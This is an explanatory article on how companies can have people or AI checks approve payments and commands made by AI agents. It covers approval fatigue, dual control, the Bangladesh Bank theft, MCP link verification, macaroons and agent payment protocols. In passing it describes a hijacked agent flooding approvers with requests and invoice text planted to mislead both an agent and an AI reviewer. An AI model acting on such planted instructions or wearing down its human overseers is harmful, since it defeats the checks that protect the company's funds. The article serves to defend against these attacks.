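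Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated requests. Forty percent would have signed a phishing request, and the same share would have given a program unlimited access to their funds. The participants were hardly any warier of these requests than of an ordinary spending request, which 43% would have signed. They were least willing to sign a legitimate but complicated transfer between two blockchains (23%), which suggests that unfamiliarity deterred them more than danger did.

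In a third study, with 128 experienced users, half saw a standard wallet screen. The others also saw a colour-coded risk rating and a plain-language summary of the request, for example, that they were letting a named program spend up to a certain sum. The second group identified risky requests more accurately and reported less mental effort. The rating may explain part of the improvement, since participants could do well by rejecting whatever was red. Even so, a payment card showing "This supplier has never used this account before" would probably help the finance manager more than another line of digits.

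### Approval fatigue

People also read requests less carefully when they have to approve more of them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's coding agent used to ask users before running most commands, and users approved 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate isn't alarming by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe.

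In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, at some point in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue. But the testers missed about 83% even near the start, so sending fewer requests would not solve the problem by itself. They may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because a bad command in the test environment could not hurt their own projects. Shell commands are also harder to judge than payments.

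Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers added very little, since they refused only six of the commands the check had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

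Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These users had replaced single approvals with standing access, mostly to get on with their work.

Attackers can cause fatigue on purpose. Many companies confirm sign-ins by sending a notification to the employee's phone, and an attacker who has the password can trigger one after another until the employee taps "Approve" to make them stop. A hijacked agent could do the same with payment requests. Kodathala and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests an agent can send, merging duplicates and locking the agent out after repeated refusals. In their simulation, flooding still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time against their own gateway. The approver was a program imitating a person, so the reliability of that figure depends on how accurate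 the imitation was.

Number matching is a common defence for sign-ins. The sign-in page displays a short number, and the employee must type it into their phone. If an attacker started the sign-in, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the employee doesn't know what to type and can't approve by reflex. The attacker can still call the employee, pretend to be from technical support and read the number out.

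Like the codes that CIBA can display, it suits agents less well, because the manager has no second screen. The company could put the number on the approval page, beside the payment details. Typing it would show that the manager had opened the page, which is better than a tap on a notification, but they could copy the number without reading the payment details. Asking for the last digits of the payee's account would at least direct their attention to the right field, but in the invoice example, the manager might copy those digits from the fraudster's email.

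### One step or the whole plan

A company can reduce the number of requests by having the manager approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that its coding agent proposed, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. People evidently engage more with plans, perhaps because a plan explains what the agent is trying to do. But the 39% doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in a plan. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and the experiment with dangerous commands tested only single requests.

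Plans also leave out details. In the morning, the invoice agent might propose to compare the day's invoices with orders and pay those that match. It hasn't yet opened the email about the supplier's new bank, so the plan contains no account number for a manager to approve. Approving the plan gives the agent standing access for the day.

Step-by-step approval also doesn't require anyone to review the combined effect of the actions. A manager who sees ten payments of €4,800 one at a time can approve each as routine without considering the €48,000 total.

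As a compromise, the European payment rule lets one authentication cover a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total amount and the named payees. Someone pointed out in a question to the European Banking Authority that one batch might contain thousands of different accounts. A list that long is easy to hash, but no manager will read it. As worded, the rule might also allow two payees' amounts to be swapped, since the total and the payees would stay the same. A hash of the complete list of payees and amounts would prevent that.

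For the invoice agent, a sensible plan approval would work like the capability to pay only registered accounts, plus a daily limit and an expiry time. The €48,000 payment would fall outside the plan, so the manager would get a separate request showing the old and new account numbers together. The manager would still have to check whether the supplier had really changed banks, and calling the supplier's usual phone number would be a better check than anything on the approval screen.

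## When does a second approver help?

A second approver helps when they can catch or refuse something that the first would let through. Organisations that require two approvals often get less of this protection than they expect. In design C, both the finance manager and a second employee must approve the €48,000 payment. The second employee will probably approve it too if they look at the same approval card, with the fraudster's account number beside a plausible note, but will probably stop it if their job is to telephone the supplier.

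### Where the two-person rule comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists "separation of privilege" among eight principles for designing secure computers. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because the owner can give the keys to different people, organisations or programs. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons.

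In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at almost the same time, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both. The US military's two-person rule also requires each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. The rule protects against a rogue or confused officer but not against a bad order, since the US president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A second employee who only confirms that the finance manager pressed the right button is in much the same position as the second officer.

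*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) describes the version that companies use, called separation of duty. It divides a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice and authorising the payment. Someone who controls all four can order from a fictitious company, record a delivery that never happened and pay the invoice, and the books will still balance. If a different person does each step, the fraud requires a conspiracy. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people at random, so that conspirators would end up working together only by chance.

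The invoice agent already does part of this work. If the company also lets it confirm deliveries or update suppliers' bank details, one hijacked program could do work that the company used to divide among several people. The company might lose that separation without anyone having decided to give it up.

### Duplicate checks, divided powers and m of n

"Dual control" can refer to quite different arrangements. In a duplicate check, two people ask the same question about the same request, which mainly guards against slips and inattention.

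When powers are divided, each person can do only part of the job. For example, the purchasing department could register a supplier's bank account after calling the supplier. The finance manager could then release money only to registered accounts. Neither could pay the fraudster alone, and the person in purchasing would have information that the approval card lacks.

Under an m-of-n rule, any m people from a list of n can approve an action, such as any two of five directors. This helps most when people are ill or on holiday. The rule doesn't by itself add new information, because two directors may still be duplicating the same check.

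### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose each reviewer misses one bad request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same request 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, or once in a hundred. But suppose the second reviewer follows the first half the time without checking. Then the pair misses

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055,

or 5.5 in a hundred. More generally, if the first reviewer misses a share p, the second misses a share q when they check properly, and the second copies the first in a share c of cases, the pair misses p × (c + (1 − c) × q).

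| How often the second reviewer copies the first | Bad requests missed, per hundred |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 |
| 10% of the time | 1.9 |
| 25% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 9.1 |
| Always | 10.0 |

If one reviewer copies the other's decision even 10% of the time, the pair misses nearly twice as many bad requests as two independent reviewers would.

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Suppose five of every hundred bad requests look genuine on the screen, and each reviewer misses those five and, independently, five of the other 95. Each still misses ten in a hundred. Together they miss the five that look genuine and about 0.3 of the others, or 5.3 in a hundred. A third reviewer looking at the same screen would reduce this only to about five. Bybit's three signers had this problem because they all relied on the same falsified web page.

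A second reviewer also helps little if both reviewers are bad at catching dangerous actions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about 86% of dangerous commands. Two such testers working independently would still miss about 75%.

The next table compares the arrangements when people are sometimes away. It assumes that each approver misses 10% of bad requests and is unreachable 10% of the time, all independently. For missed bad requests, it assumes that everyone on the list responds and that one refusal doesn't block the payment.

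| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests delayed because too few people are available |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring two people to both approve nearly doubles the delays of a single approver, while requiring any two of three reduces delays and improves safety. Longer lists of approvers are less safe, because an attacker who needs any two accounts has three possible pairs on a list of three and 45 on a list of ten. The company can recover some of the lost safety by letting any refusal stop the request.

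### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have used two-person checks for decades. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

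The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed some kind of double-check for 93.5% of them. But only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. Nearly all the others were "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose they had calculated.

Westbrook and colleagues found no significant benefit from these mandatory checks. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where a double-check was optional, nurses did one for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. People may check more carefully when they have decided a check is worthwhile. However, the optional checks were not randomly assigned, so the nurses who asked for them may simply have been more careful already.

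The study shows that people can follow a two-person checking rule almost every time yet rarely check independently. It recorded only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well independent checking works.

Other evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

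*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 14 studies, helps explain how checks go wrong. Nurses had trouble finding a free colleague, got interrupted or thought the risk was low. In one British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of the 15 steps in a check more than 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. That step requires the most thought, so a second person could probably contribute the most there. Junior nurses were also reluctant to challenge senior ones, which is a good reason not to choose an assistant as the finance manager's second approver.

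A second check seemed pointless to nurses when the dose was familiar. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, calls the primed checks "performative at best". One nurse said of a repeated dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Suppliers' bank accounts also usually stay the same, which is why approvers miss a changed one.

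Two people may discuss an error without recognising it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers observed 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't recognise that it was wrong. This is an unusually hard test because people have less time to think in an emergency than when approving invoices.

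Approval software has some advantages over a ward. It can hide the first person's decision and comments until the second has decided, though it can't stop the two from talking. It could also hide the account number from the second person and have them type in the number the supplier gives by phone. The software would then compare the two numbers, so neither employee could just agree with what was already there.

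Each double-check in Westbrook and colleagues' study took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, checking sixty stationery orders would take more than six hours, while checking one payment to a new account would take about six minutes.

### When redundancy makes people careless

Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear facilities can make them less secure. An extra guard may be a thief. Guards may also work less carefully because they expect their colleagues to notice any trouble. Managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

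Two approvers can be worse than one if each relies on the other to catch mistakes. Suppose a manager working alone misses 10% of bad requests, but two people who rely on each other miss 35% each. Even if their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same bad request about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). To do better than the lone manager, each would have to miss less than about 32%.

A company can also cancel the benefit of a second approver by taking greater risks. If the second approver reduces missed frauds from ten in a hundred to one in a hundred, but the company then lets its agent propose payments ten times as large, the expected loss is unchanged.

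These are reasons to be careful, but they don't show that second approvers usually do harm. Westbrook and colleagues found that primed checks did little good, but didn't find that they increased errors. Sagan's argument weighs against adding approvers just because a payment is important, without giving each one something specific to check.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They sent 35 payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the bank had an account. The instructions went through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments.

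Software for SWIFT lets a bank require one operator to create a message and another to approve it. SWIFT later said the attackers had obtained valid credentials for operators authorized to create, approve and submit messages. The second approval added no protection because the attackers could both create and approve a message, whether they used several stolen accounts or one with too many permissions. Their malware also interfered with the printer that produced a paper record of transfers, so the bank's staff did not see the usual confirmations.

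The New York Fed carried out five of the instructions, worth $101 million, and blocked the rest. One of the five was a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka. Reuters reported that Deutsche Bank, which was routing the transfer, queried a misspelling of "foundation" in the recipient's name, and Bangladesh Bank got that money back. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared into casinos.

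Spotting a misspelling is a simple check, but the person who spotted it worked for another organisation, on computers the thieves did not control. Even two honest, alert approvers at Bangladesh Bank could have had no chance to object, because the thieves needed only their credentials.

For design C, the two employees should not share a laptop, password manager or recovery desk. If one help-desk employee can replace both people's hardware keys, that employee, or anyone who tricks them, can give both approvals.

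### Two clicks or two people?

Missile keys and safe-deposit keys work for whoever holds them, but they can still enforce dual control because they are hard to copy and because the locks can be placed too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once. Approval links are easy to copy, and one person who has both links can use them both.

Suppose the company replaced the sign-ins in design C with two emailed links, one for each employee, and released the money once both had been used. The server could verify that it had received two different tokens, but not that two people had sent them. The second employee might have forwarded their link to the manager before going on holiday. Both emails might arrive in a shared finance mailbox. A mail scanner could open both links within seconds, and an agent with access to both mailboxes could press both buttons.

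One person could click both approval links, so the server needs to identify who is clicking and reject a second approval from the same person. It also has to check that neither approver gave the agent its task. Otherwise, a manager could tell the agent to make a payment and then act as one of the two people checking it.

Sign-ins make these comparisons possible, but only between accounts rather than people. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that several individuals can share one account. One person also commonly has several accounts. An administrator, for example, may have one for everyday work and another for special tasks. The company therefore has to link every account to one employee and count employees rather than accounts. Even then, a colleague who borrows the manager's key and PIN can appear to be two people.

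### How Google, AWS and GitHub do it

Google uses a form of dual control called multi-party authorization, described in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book by Google engineers (Adkins, Beyer et al., 2020). When an employee requests something sensitive, such as access to a live system, a colleague must approve the request first.

The book points out a weakness similar to Bangladesh Bank's. Employees of a large company tend to use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who breaks into one may be able to break into a second and approve the request. Google therefore required authorization from a separate, more secure device, such as a phone. A colleague must still approve, because a dishonest employee has both their own computer and their own phone. Google also offers customers of Workspace, its office software, a simpler form of dual control, in which one administrator's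 change to certain security settings takes effect only after another approves it.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers m-of-n approval. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* gives the example of a protected store of backups, where a team must approve a request to create a way of restoring them. Each team must have at least three approvers and require at least two approvals. AWS recommends setting the threshold below the team's size, so that one absence doesn't block requests.

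Each AWS approver has a user ID in the company's directory. Approvers receive an email about a request, but they view and answer the request in a separate portal. Someone who steals the email learns about the request but can't use the email to approve it. Changes to the team also need the team's approval, so the administrator who manages it can't quietly replace its members.

The product also addresses a serious problem: approvers leave or stop responding. AWS counts someone as inactive if they have ignored two or more sessions or can no longer sign in. Administrators have been able to run test approvals to find inactive approvers since March 2026, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026). These tests show whether approvers can be reached, but not whether they read what they approve. A company could check that by occasionally sending a harmless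 request with an obvious error and seeing who refuses it.

Many companies store and review their software on GitHub. When a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, a company can require one or more colleagues to approve it before it becomes part of the product. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, can also open pull requests. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that a user's own approval of a Copilot pull request won't count towards the required number, and that another reviewer must approve it.

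Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that this rule preserves an independent review. It treats the developer who gave Copilot the task much like the code's author. Without the rule, a developer who can't approve their own code could have Copilot write it and then approve it without anyone else reviewing it.

The invoice agent needs the same rule. If the finance manager told it to pay the supplier, the manager's approval only confirms their own request, so a company that wants dual control still needs somebody else to approve the payment. But GitHub's rule only matters if the company requires approvals, and a colleague who approves whatever Copilot writes will satisfy it.

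### Can a second AI count?

Since September 2026, Copilot has also been able to approve pull requests, and its approval satisfies the review requirement just as a teammate's would. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If someone changes the code after Copilot approves it, GitHub dismisses the approval, which is a form of action binding.

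A week earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. If a company also counts Copilot's approval on those pull requests and requires only one approval, the agent could write code and Copilot could approve it without a person reading it. Companies that turn on both features should make sure a person reads any code that matters before it is approved.

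AI reviewers don't get bored, which is the argument for using them. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Saltzer and Schroeder expected that a program might hold one of the two keys. For a duplicate check on routine work, an AI reviewer may well be better than a tired colleague.

However, the software's mistakes may not be independent of people's. Anthropic's check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of those, but they refused only six. Evidently, the dangerous commands that the software missed also tended to be harder for people to recognize.

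Two AI models may have even more in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study tested multiple-choice questions, not payment approvals, but the result is a reason not to assume that two models give independent opinions.

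An attacker can also target both models at once. If the reviewer reads the invoice that misled the agent, the instructions planted in it may mislead the reviewer too. Giving the reviewer only the payment record and the supplier's history would help, but a company that already checks account numbers against a verified list has little need for a second AI to check them.

Dual control is supposed to prevent any one person from acting alone. If the same administrator writes the instructions for both the agent and the AI reviewer, that administrator, or someone who steals their account, can arrange both the request and its approval. Better models won't prevent this. An AI reviewer can reasonably be allowed to stop a payment or send it to a person, but its approval should not reduce the number of people the company requires to approve the payment.

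### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act will require a second person to check matches from remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces from a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act calls them "natural persons", so a second AI can't fill the role. The provision doesn't cover a fingerprint scan that only confirms that the finance manager is the person signing in.

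The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the serious consequences of a false match as the reason for requiring two people. It allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system, so they could sit side by side, like nurses doing a primed check. "Separately" should mean more than the second person agreeing with the first, but a company could easily comply in name only.

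Police, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person requirement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exemption could remove the safeguard in some of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

The European Commission's *Article 12* also requires these systems to be able to log when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced the match and who verified the results. Two anonymous approval links would not meet the last requirement. Even a log with two names and times might not show whether the second person had already seen the first person's answer.

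Neither duty applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on July 27. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the obligations for this category of system will now apply from December 2, 2027.

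## Can a link carry an identity check?

A link can lead to an approval request without giving the person who opens it permission to approve. The emails that AWS sends its approvers work this way. In the invoice example, the finance manager would get a link ending in `/requests/8841`, which opens the company's sign-in page. After the manager signs in, the server looks up request 8841 and checks that the manager's account is allowed to approve it. The request number doesn't have to be secret, because the link alone only opens the sign-in page.

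This is design B with a shortcut to the right page. The server still has to check that the person who signs in is the right one for this request, which is easy to leave out.

### URL mode in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the program that provides an agent's tools is called a server. During a tool call, the server sometimes needs something from the user, such as a password or a decision. *Elicitation*, part of the July 2026 version of the standard, defines two ways to ask for it. In form mode, the application running the agent displays a form and can read the answers. In URL mode, the server supplies a web address, and the user deals with the server directly in a browser. URL mode first appeared in the November 2025 version, for passwords, payments and anything else the application shouldn't have access to. The standard still carries a warning that the design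 may change.

If the invoice agent's payment tool used URL mode, an approval would have four steps:

1. The agent calls `pay_supplier`. The server replies that it needs the user's input and includes a message and a link.
2. The application shows the manager the full address and asks whether to open it.
3. The manager agrees, and the browser opens a page where the manager signs in and reviews the payment.
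4. The application repeats the call. The server checks its own records and pays only if the manager has approved.

When the manager agrees to open the link, the application sends "accept" to the server. A developer could easily mistake that for consent to the payment and have the server release the money before the manager has seen the page. A hijacked application could also send "accept" without asking the manager.

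Several of the standard's rules address leaks that affect ordinary approval links. The server must not put credentials or personal information in the link. Nor may it send a link that is already authenticated, because a malicious application could use it to impersonate the user. The application must not fetch the page in advance, as mail scanners do, and must open it where neither the application nor the language model can see what the user types. A server can't check whether an application obeys, so the most valuable rule is the ban on authenticated links, which protects the user even when the application is malicious.

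### Alice's link and Bob's account

The standard also requires the server to verify who opens the link, and gives an example attack to show why. Suppose a server can fetch its users' files from a separate storage company once the users give permission. Alice and Bob both use this server, and Alice wants Bob's files.

1. Alice asks her agent for something that needs the storage company. The server creates a link to that company's permission page.
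2. Alice doesn't open the link. She sends it to Bob with a plausible excuse.
3. Bob opens it, signs in to his own storage account and gives permission. He believes he is connecting the account to his own profile on the server.
4. The storage company sends Bob's browser back to the server with the result.
5. The server recognises the request as Alice's and stores the access to Bob's files under her name.

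Alice can now have her agent read Bob's files. She didn't steal a password, and Bob signed in properly on the real website, as the victim does in device-code phishing. The attack worked because the server didn't check that the person who finished the request had also started it.

To prevent this, the server has the link open one of its own pages before the permission page. On that page, it compares two account identifiers. One comes from the sign-in that Alice's application used when it triggered the request, and the other comes from the cookie in the browser that opened the link. If Bob opens Alice's link, the identifiers are "alice" and "bob", so the server stops him before he can give permission. If Alice opens it, the identifiers match, and she can only connect her own storage account.

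Both identifiers have to come from sign-ins that the server can verify. The standard's example of what not to trust is a typed message such as "I am joe@example.com". Alice can also edit the link, so the server should store the expected identifier itself rather than read it from the address. A server without a website can't use a cookie, so it needs another way to compare the two users. The standard leaves that method to the developer.

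The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors, has adapted the same model. It requires developers to tie each request to a verified user only if the software authenticates users.

A company would have to change MCP's identity check for approvals, because it requires the person who opens the link to be the person who started the request. If an accounts clerk started the invoice agent, the clerk could open the link and the finance manager could not. The approval page should instead check the signed-in account against the list of permitted approvers and, under dual control, reject the clerk's account.

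### Macaroons

In these examples, the identity check exists only on the server that receives the link. A token can also contain the identity condition itself, which is useful when the token passes between services that don't share a list of users. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token of this kind. A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of restrictions, called caveats. Its holder can attenuate it by adding caveats without contacting the server, but can't remove any.

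The method relies on HMAC, a kind of hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. Nobody can calculate the result without the key, or work out the key from the result. For the €48,000 payment, the payment service invents a secret key, K, and calculates a chain:

```
S0 = HMAC(K,  "request 8841")
S1 = HMAC(S0, "account = 20417736")
S2 = HMAC(S1, "amount = 48000.00 EUR")
S3 = HMAC(S2, "time < 2026-12-05 18:00")
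```

Each result is the key for the next line. The finished macaroon contains the request number, the three caveats and S3, but none of the earlier results. The payment service gives it to the company's approval gateway.

The gateway has S3, so it can add a fourth caveat by calculating HMAC(S3, new caveat). To remove the time limit, it would need S2, which it can't work out from S3. Deleting the words "time < 2026-12-05 18:00" wouldn't help either, because the payment service recalculates the whole chain from K and compares the last result. Anyone who kept a copy from before the new caveat can still use that copy, so a caveat restricts only the people who receive the macaroon afterwards.

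At this stage the macaroon is an approval link with limits, and anyone who has it can release the payment. The gateway can add an identity check with a third-party caveat, a condition that another service has to confirm. Here, the company's identity provider has to confirm that the finance manager has signed in.

1. The gateway invents a random key, R. It encrypts R together with "user = finance manager" so that only the identity provider can read them. It also encrypts R with S3, so that the payment service can recover it.
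2. It adds both encrypted pieces as the fourth caveat, which gives S4 = HMAC(S3, both pieces). It then emails the manager a link containing the macaroon.
3. The manager opens the link. Software on the page sends the first piece to the identity provider, which decrypts it, reads the condition and asks the manager to sign in.
4. The identity provider returns a second macaroon, called a discharge. Its chain starts from R instead of K, and it can have caveats of its own, such as an expiry time five minutes away.
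5. The page ties the discharge to this payment by hashing the last results of the two chains together. It sends both macaroons to the payment service.
6. The payment service recalculates the first chain from K. When it reaches S3, it can decrypt R and check the discharge. It pays if both chains are correct and every caveat holds.

A thief who finds the email has the first macaroon but can't get the discharge without signing in as the manager. If the manager's browser mistakenly sends a discharge to a phishing site, step 5 prevents the site from reusing it with another macaroon that has the same caveat. A thief who copies both macaroons after step 5 can still use them until the discharge expires, so a five-minute expiry is safer than a one-day expiry.

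The condition in this example is also a little too weak. The identity provider never receives the amount or the account, and the manager might sign in just because a page prompted them to. The gateway could write a stronger condition, "the finance manager has approved H", where H is the hash of the payment record. The company's approval page would confirm that condition after showing the manager the payment details.

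A macaroon is also poor evidence outside the company. Only the payment service can check one, because checking requires K, and anyone with K could have forged the macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues describe a version with public-key signatures that avoids this problem, but they preferred HMAC because it is faster. On their test server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature, a common public-key type, took 458 microseconds. That difference could matter to a website with millions of users but not to a manager who approves two payments a day, so the public-key version seems better for approvals.

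Encrypting the condition hides the manager's name from the payment service. This suits the paper's main example, in which someone shares a private photo with members of a group at another website. But a company will usually want the name in its payment records, so it would have to add it from the identity provider's log.

Macaroons have not become a standard. Madden (2024) looked back at them after ten years and noted that they work with OAuth tokens, but gave the lack of a standard and the quirks of the best-known software library as reasons not to use them.

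### Tokens that need a private key

A proof-of-possession token doesn't work for someone who has only copied it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines such a token for OAuth, the system whose tokens thieves took from Drift.

The software that will use the token generates a pair of keys and keeps the private key. The sign-in server ties the token to the public key. With every later request, the software sends the token and a newly signed proof containing the request's type and web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The receiving server checks the signature against the public key. Someone who finds only the token in a log can't produce that signature. If Drift's tokens had worked this way, the thieves would also have needed its private keys, though they might have found both in the same place.

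DPoP protects the tokens that the approval page or the agent uses after a sign-in. It doesn't protect an emailed link, because a link can't sign anything.

DPoP identifies a key, not a person. Fett and colleagues write that a proof is "not an authentication or access control mechanism" by itself. They give the example of a bank employee who generates future-dated proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine, where the employee can later use them and avoid the bank's audit controls. The bank's server would receive valid signatures from the right key, even though the key never left the office. The server can defend against this by issuing an unpredictable value shortly before each use and requiring it in the proof, much like WebAuthn's challenge. Even then, malicious code on the approval page could use the key for as long as the page is open.

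DPoP doesn't provide action binding either. The proof covers the web address only up to any question mark and leaves out the request body, where software normally puts the amount and account number. The proof for a payment of €48,000 would therefore fit one of €480,000 sent to the same address. Encryption keeps outsiders from changing the body in transit, but the proof can't show afterwards which payment it accompanied. The standard allows developers to add more of the request to the proof, and a company that uses DPoP for payments should do so.

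### What current designs bind

Several recent designs for agents combine these methods. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes tokens tied to both the agent that uses them and the person or agent that grants them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is for purchases that agents make. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to prove what a customer authorised, and *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (Mastercard, 2026) sets out the draft.

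| | Capability tokens | Agent Payments Protocol | Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose key shows consent | The user's | The user's, or that of the company providing the agent | The user's device, which the card provider vouches for |
| Is the agent's key included? | Yes | Only if the user will be away | Only if the user will be away |
| What the approval covers | Limits, such as a budget | One exact purchase, or limits | One exact purchase, or limits |
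| Can one agent delegate to another? | Yes, within narrower limits | Not in the current version | The draft describes only one agent |
| Status | Proposal | Version 0.2, with sample code | Draft 0.1, with sample code |

AP2's process for when the user is present is the closest match to approving the €48,000 payment. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the shopping cart's contents. Conventional software, with no language model involved, displays the cart to the user and obtains two signed statements, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. Both contain a hash of the signed cart, so nobody can attach them to a different purchase.

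The merchant's signature could also help where a hash cannot. If the company already knew Hartmann Paper's public key, it would notice that the supplier hadn't signed the new account number. The company must have learned the key before the fraud, because a fraudster can sign a false invoice with their own key, and someone who believes an emailed note about a new bank might also believe one about a new key.

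When the user will be away, AP2 uses open mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The user authenticates, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs the conditions together with the agent's public key. When the agent finds a match, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase. The merchant can check that the purchase meets the conditions and that the right agent signed. A merchant who isn't sure can bring the user back to approve the exact cart.

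AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key instead of the user's. A merchant who checks that signature learns that the company vouches for the user's consent. That may be enough for buying a pair of shoes, but it is weaker evidence than the user's own signature. A service that uses either kind of signature can truthfully advertise AP2.

AP2 forbids an agent to try an open mandate again unless the last attempt failed, so that it can't make several purchases with one mandate. That rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the participant an attacker is most likely to have hijacked. One merchant can't see what the agent has shown another, although the provider of the payment details might notice the reuse. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* reports that EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, has suggested a shared service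 that could track whether a mandate is still active. Merchants could then check the mandate without trusting the agent, though they would all depend on that service.

Verifiable Intent uses a chain of up to three signatures. The card provider signs a credential that lasts about a year and contains the customer's email address, the last four digits of the card and a public key belonging to the customer's device. The device then signs either an exact purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. If it signs limits, they include the agent's public key, and the agent signs the final purchase, which is valid for about five minutes. A payment network can trace the purchase back through these signatures to the customer's device and card.

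This connects the key to a person better than DPoP does, because the card provider vouches for it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, goes further, describing the result as including the consumer's "verified identity". But Mastercard's draft does not cover customer enrolment or key handling. A thief who persuades the card provider to register a new phone would get a valid chain, just as a thief who replaces the manager's hardware key gets valid signatures.

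Some limits are also weaker than others. Software can check the amount and the merchant, but a product's brand, colour and size are included only for information. An agent told to buy a racket for under $300 could therefore pass every automatic check and still buy the wrong racket.

Subramanian and Sengupta of Accenture Labs focus more on delegation. In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent $5,000 for a trip to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token that lets it hold seats worth up to $1,500 but not pay for them. After the user approves the whole plan, the coordinator revokes that token and issues a new one that permits payment of an exact amount. An airline can check that each token in the chain allows no more than the one before it. It should also require the user's signature for the change from holding to paying, because a hijacked coordinator could otherwise pretend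 that the user had agreed.

The proposal keeps private keys in a separate program, called a wallet, that the language model can't read. Cancelling a token is harder. An airline that checks tokens without contacting anybody won't learn that the user has cancelled one. Subramanian and Sengupta would accept a short delay for an online check, or issue tokens that last about five minutes and need renewing. Either is a minor inconvenience when a person has already taken an hour to approve.

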